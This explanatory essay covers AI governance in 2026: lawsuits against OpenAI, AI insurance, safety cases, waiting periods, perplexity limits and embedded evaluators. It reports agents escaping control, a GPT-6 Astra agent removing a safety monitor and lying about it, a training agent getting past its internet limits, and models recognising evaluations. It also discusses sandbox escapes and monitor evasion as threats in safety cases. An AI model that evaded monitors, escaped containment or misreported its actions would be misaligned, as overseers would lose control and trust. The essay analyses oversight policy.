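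State attorneys general have taken the easier approach of suing over harm that has occurred and asking for orders that also limit future risks. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state says OpenAI told it of more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during testing. The state wants injunctions, the surrender of any profits from misconduct, and $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted 80 cases as 80 violations, the penalty would be $200,000, so the injunctions matter far more to OpenAI unless the court counts many more violations.

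Florida sued OpenAI in June and asked the judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other attorneys general sued on 14 October, claiming that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They also want to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*). The suits are about chatbots' effects on users, which have little to do with recursive self-improvement, so a judge may accept the claims and still refuse to restrict model development.

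Companies can also be sued for slowing down. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate case alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow AI development. A company that delays a model on its own runs little risk of such a lawsuit, but competitors that agree on a delay may need a law that permits it.

### How an insurer puts a price on a forecast

An organisation that buys insurance pays a premium now to cover a possible future loss. The basic premium is the chance of a claim multiplied by what the insurer would pay, and the insurer adds its expenses, a profit margin and an allowance for uncertainty. If the insurer inspects its customers and charges safer ones less, customers have an immediate financial reason to take precautions.

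In the running example, suppose the company buys $100 million of cover and the precaution cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 1%. The basic premium falls from $5 million to $1 million. The $4 million saving equals what the precaution was already worth to the company, but it is now certain and appears in the annual budget. The $10 million precaution pays for itself only if the cover reaches $250 million, or 25% of the loss, so that the premium falls from $12.5 million to $2.5 million. A company with $100 million in assets has no reason to buy that much cover, because most of it would protect other people, and this is the usual argument for making insurance compulsory.

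If an insurer cannot tell whether a company has taken a precaution, it charges the same premium either way, and the insurance makes the company less careful. If the policy excludes the risk, the company bears it and keeps whatever reason it had to be careful, but its managers have no premium they could use to compare precautions.

Insurers usually set prices from past claims. There are none for a catastrophe that has not yet happened, and a record without one is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Ten years without a disaster would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual probability of up to 26%. Past claims are also a poor guide to the risks of new, more capable models.

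Insurers can also face many claims at once when customers rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $20 million. If they all come from one fault in a shared model, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing each year and a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. It needs far more capital in the second case, although the expected loss is the same.

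These difficulties have led insurers to sell narrow policies and exclude the rest. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Filing an exclusion allows an insurer to use it but does not mean it has, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. For now, older exclusions, such as those for cyber incidents or professional services, may block more AI claims than the new ones.

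Specialist cover has grown at the same time. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering insurance through Lloyd's of London against losses from underperforming AI systems. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combined insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits, so customers must show good practice before they can buy cover. This is close to the mechanism in the example. But some of the new policies insure a model only if the customer has declared it and uses it for the declared purpose. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which, taken literally, could rule out most frontier models.

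AI developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not fully pay for Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other people's losses without limit. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to provide enough cover for a catastrophe, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

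National Law Review compares AI insurance with the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers unintentionally covered attacks under general policies, then excluded them, and finally sold separate cover. AI insurance may well develop in the same way for everyday failures, which will produce plenty of claims. The comparison is less reassuring for catastrophes, because insurers learned to price cyberattacks from thousands of survivable ones.

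### The nuclear precedent

Insurers can cover a danger before they have much loss data if the law limits what they may have to pay, as happened with nuclear power in the United States. In 1957 a US government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. No such accident had happened at an American commercial plant. Insurers formed pools that together offered $60 million of cover, but companies said they would not build reactors without protection from larger claims. Congress responded the same year with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for an accident at the total, $560 million.

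The cap was 8% of the forecast property damage, and the private insurance was less than 1%. The operators' share was far below the level at which a precaution would be worth its cost in the running example. The Act made compensation available and helped an industry to start, but the government relied mainly on licences and inspections to keep reactors safe.

Congress later replaced the government's money with a mutual scheme. Each large reactor must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of the scheme's roughly 95 reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total cover to around $16 billion. Every operator can lose money from another's accident, and therefore has a reason to care how other plants are run. The insurers also inspect plants. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they paid about $71 million,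 well within their cover.

Cristian Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that frontier AI developers should be under a similar scheme, with strict but limited liability and compulsory insurance. It would cover events that could easily have caused a catastrophe as well as those that did. He expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, because they would lose money if the rules were too weak. This might work for accidents with losses in the billions, and compulsory cover would prevent the most careless developer from saving money by going uninsured.

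A mutual scheme would be harder to build for AI. About 95 reactors can share a loss, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so five companies would each have to promise $50 billion to raise $250 billion. Reactor operators mostly served separate areas and had little to gain from hurrying, while AI companies compete for the same customers. A damaged reactor also stays in one place, but people can copy stolen model weights anywhere. A liability cap is particularly dangerous for AI because it lowers the company's share of the largest losses, which is already too small. In the example, a cap below $250 million would leave the company with no financial reason to take the precaution. Nuclear regulators could accept a low cap because they could also prevent accidents by refusing permission to operate.

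## Checks required before training or release

The owner of a nuclear reactor may not start it until a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. An American AI company can usually train and release a model unless something shows that it is dangerous, even if the evidence of its safety is incomplete. Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed checks that would move AI developers closer to the reactor owner's position, and they have begun to try some of them.

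A check required before training or release gives a company a reason to investigate a danger now, because every week without an answer delays its model. Conditional commitments have the same advantage, but they also give staff a reason to conclude that a model has not reached the trigger. If the company must instead show that a model is safe, its staff have a reason to accept weak evidence, so it matters a great deal who judges that evidence.

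### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety-critical industries used such cases long before AI companies did (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy.

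A safety case starts with a claim. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that would together establish it, and each of those needs evidence. Suppose a company claims that a model in training will not reach the internet during the next week. An invented case might look like this:

| What the argument requires | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sandbox, the closed environment where the model runs, will probably hold | Equally capable models tried to escape and nearly always failed |
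| If it fails, staff will stop the run in time | In drills, monitors caught 95% of staged escapes |
| The model will not become much more capable before the next check | Versions saved earlier in the run improved slowly |

Setting out the argument lets a reviewer see where it is weak. Suppose that the sandbox has a 1% chance of failing in a given week and that monitors miss 5% of escapes. If the two failures are unrelated, the chance of an unnoticed escape is 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. But a model that can break out of a sandbox may also be able to switch off the monitor. If it does so in one escape out of five, the chance is

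0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.24%,

which is almost five times as high. There is some reason to worry about this. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that operators should have to satisfy a regulator that their platforms were safe. Safety cases can fail badly, however. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people who prepared it assumed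 that the aircraft was already safe.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documents before large reinforcement learning runs continue. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

Some of OpenAI's guidelines address the problem that Haddon-Cave found. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the case must look for flaws in it and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If staff discover a fault that undermines the case, they must pause all runs that depend on it. A run also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority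 alert in time.

Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so the company can still approve a weak case if all of them want the run to continue. Outside auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case, but they have no veto. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Even so, thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought they would be a huge improvement on current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full, though perhaps not enough.

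### What a case can show about a model that does not exist

Before a training run starts, nobody can test the model it will produce, so the evidence has to come from smaller models, earlier models or the safeguards.

In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest training run while it used smaller models to study model behaviour and test its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It resumed the large run on 28 August, and about three weeks later an agent in training got past the limits on its internet access. No public information links that agent to the large run, but containment was one of the safeguards OpenAI had spent August strengthening.

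Evidence from an earlier model can also mislead. Thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse on alignment tests than its predecessor and was less honest about which actions it had taken. A safety case that assumed the new model would be at least as well aligned as the old one would have been wrong.

Evidence about containment carries over better to a new model, because containment doesn't depend on the model's goals. But it shows only that the sandbox held against the models that tested it. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they should be isolated from, but a new model may be stronger than any of the models used in those tests.

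A company can make a better case for continuing a run than for starting one, because it can test the latest saved version of the model, argue only that the next short stretch of training is safe, and then test again. Testing after each short stretch also makes it less likely that a capability will appear between tests, but it doesn't help much if the model recognises the tests. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become more aware of when someone is evaluating them and current methods of checking alignment to get worse. If he is right, good safety cases will become harder to make and training should slow down. If runs continue on schedule while the tests get worse, OpenAI has probably lowered its standard.

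### Waiting periods

Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research to make future models more capable. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the rule exempts work on security, alignment and safety once the company has cleared the model for internal use. Amodei wants a law that would set a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities and let a qualified agency extend it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

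The wait delays the next model by less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Let w be the waiting period, and k the factor by which the new model would speed up research compared with the previous one. The new model would have done the same work in w/k, so the delay is

w − w/k = w(1 − 1/k),

as long as the next model takes longer than w to build. If the new model would make research 20% faster, a 14-day wait costs Anthropic a little over two days and a 90-day wait costs 15. If it would double the speed of research, the costs are seven days and 45. The rule is therefore cheap when each model is only slightly better than the last, and slows the company most when a new model would speed up research dramatically. It doesn't set a maximum pace, because older models could keep getting faster at building new ones while the newest waits.

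Two weeks is enough for some useful checks. Anthropic needed less than a week in 2025 to establish that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was less dangerous than its staff had feared. But OpenAI took 25 days to develop safeguards for Astra that it considered good enough for release, and METR's investigation at Anthropic lasted 78 days. The laboratory trial with novices ran for most of a summer, and its results appeared months later. Amodei's longer period would therefore allow an outside investigation, but probably not a new trial on biological weapons.

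The exemption for safety work is sensible, since the purpose of waiting is to study the model, but it leaves Anthropic with difficult judgements about which work qualifies. For example, a better way to catch a model cheating on its training tasks makes the model safer and the training more effective. The rule also does not protect the company from a model that misbehaves while doing safety research.

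A fixed waiting period can also end before regulators have the evidence they need. American merger law addresses this problem by allowing extensions. Large companies must wait, usually for 30 days, before they complete a merger. If regulators ask for more information, the wait continues until the companies have supplied it and the regulators have had time to read it. The extension in Amodei's proposal could work similarly if an agency used it whenever the evidence was incomplete.

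### Limits on how well a model predicts data

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers use a shared measure of progress based on how well a model predicts text and code. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its average error over N tokens is

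loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test data, which come from the company's own code. That is a perplexity of 2.7, so the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91.

According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once its models' loss fell below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects more such abilities to emerge at a loss between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

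OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on a limit that they will not cross until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He reportedly gave no value for the first limit and no date (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

This measure is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to identify the danger first. Developers can also predict the loss of a large model fairly well from smaller ones, so a company would know before a run whether it was likely to cross the limit. Common limits would also make it easier for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that this is difficult now because companies' thresholds differ so much.

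Nobody knows how to tell from a model's loss (its error in predicting text) how dangerous the model is. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason step by step, which the measure does not capture. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, added that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

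Comparing the losses of different companies' models is also hard. Suppose two models predict text equally well, with a loss of 0.2 per character, but one divides text into tokens of four characters and the other into tokens of five. Their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, a gap two and a half times as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring loss per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to agree on secret test data that none of them had trained on.

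Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless considers perplexity a natural thing to track and limit. It would probably work best as one of several measures. If a model crossed the limit on any of them, the company would have to stop and show that it could monitor the model. The required evidence is at least as important as the limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it.

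### Embedded evaluators

An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor whose access to an AI company is similar to an employee's. Amodei wants these evaluators to check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished models. Outsiders could then check claims they now have to take on trust, such as a company's claim that it has delayed a training run.

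Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic, but with narrower access than an employee has. thezvi credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but says they have not delivered everything they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. American regulators assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. The examiners report to a public agency, have a legal right to see the bank's records, and keep their access even if the bank dislikes their findings. AI evaluators currently need the company's invitation, and the company can decide how much of the evidence the public sees, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

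Bank regulators can also restrict what a bank does. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing until it improved its governance and controls, after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Fed lifted the limit more than seven years later. Embedded evaluators have no comparable power to stop a training run.

Even bank supervisors can see a problem and fail to act in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough. An evaluator's warning is likely to have even less effect unless someone is required to respond to it before the next training run.

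### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
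3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help to build its successors, except in safety work.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values.

The second principle's power to block would change the most, because it would let someone outside the company refuse permission. Thezvi supports the principles but doubts that the reports and tests will have much effect. He thinks a company could easily meet the literal terms of a reporting rule, and notes that Anthropic already has one framework for California's law and another for its own policy.

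Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. This is a change from Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which earlier in 2026 accepted that a federal law could override state rules on the safety matters it covered.

None of the checks has to wait for an incident, but they differ in who can waive them.

| Check | Who can waive it? | What starts it? | What happens if evidence of safety is missing? |
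|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | OpenAI | A large run of reinforcement learning | The run should not continue |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic | A new frontier model | The wait ends anyway |
| Pachocki's shared limit | Not settled | A measured score | Developers stop at the limit |
| Embedded evaluators | The company that admits them | Nothing; the access is continuous | The evaluators can only report it |
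| Amodei's proposed law | The regulator, within limits set by Congress | Training, internal use or release | The regulator may refuse permission |

Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Until the law requires such checks, a company under commercial pressure can therefore drop any it has started.

### Fears of powerful regulators and protected incumbents

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argues that Amodei explains in detail how to align AI but doesn't explain how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, would write the rules and keep everyone else out. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office", a reference to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

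A more detailed version of this objection concerns the supply of inspectors. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed assessors to judge whether their safety frameworks are good enough. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the newsletter amuse, criticises the bill by comparing it to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges, each appointment takes nine months, and engineers never learn why a design failed. The shortage of inspectors would then have the effect of a ban.

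That rule would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, so a shortage of assessors would hurt the incumbents first. The concern about unexplained refusals is stronger, and a law could address it by requiring published standards, written reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal. But if the model were automatically approved when a deadline passed, the company could again proceed despite missing evidence.

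The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* favours flexible, usually voluntary standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, over top-down mandates. Such standards are easier to update as the science improves, but they can't force a company to wait for evidence before going ahead.

### Rivals and competition law

Critics also doubt that China would slow down. Amodei estimates that American models are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and wants tighter export controls on chips to protect that lead. By a rough estimate from the waiting-period formula, a 90-day wait would delay each generation by 45 days if each new model doubled the speed of research. A six-month lead would then last about four generations if Chinese developers kept to their pace. That leaves room for precautions now, but not for a permanent American rule without an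 agreement abroad.

American companies could coordinate among themselves, but Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law forbids many agreements between rivals to hold back products, and good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. Agreeing on how to test models is less legally risky than agreeing on when to release them. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. It could develop the tests while Congress decides whether to authorise limits.

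### Critics who want stronger measures

Other critics think the checks would allow far too much. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, who says that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The calculation above supports his claim for the waiting period alone. The capability thresholds could slow progress much more, depending on where they are set, but nobody has proposed values for them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

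Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of the essay but does not trust Anthropic to support it. The only federal bill the company had backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic supports it.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, make the more basic objection that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a model might become, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. A rule that requires evidence of safety should in principle prevent this, because a regulator who cannot judge a model should refuse permission. But that could mean refusing every frontier model for years while the companies, their investors and much of the government pressed for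 approval. Westover and Sheffield in effect predict that regulators would give in, and an agency with no agreed tests and few experts of its own probably would.
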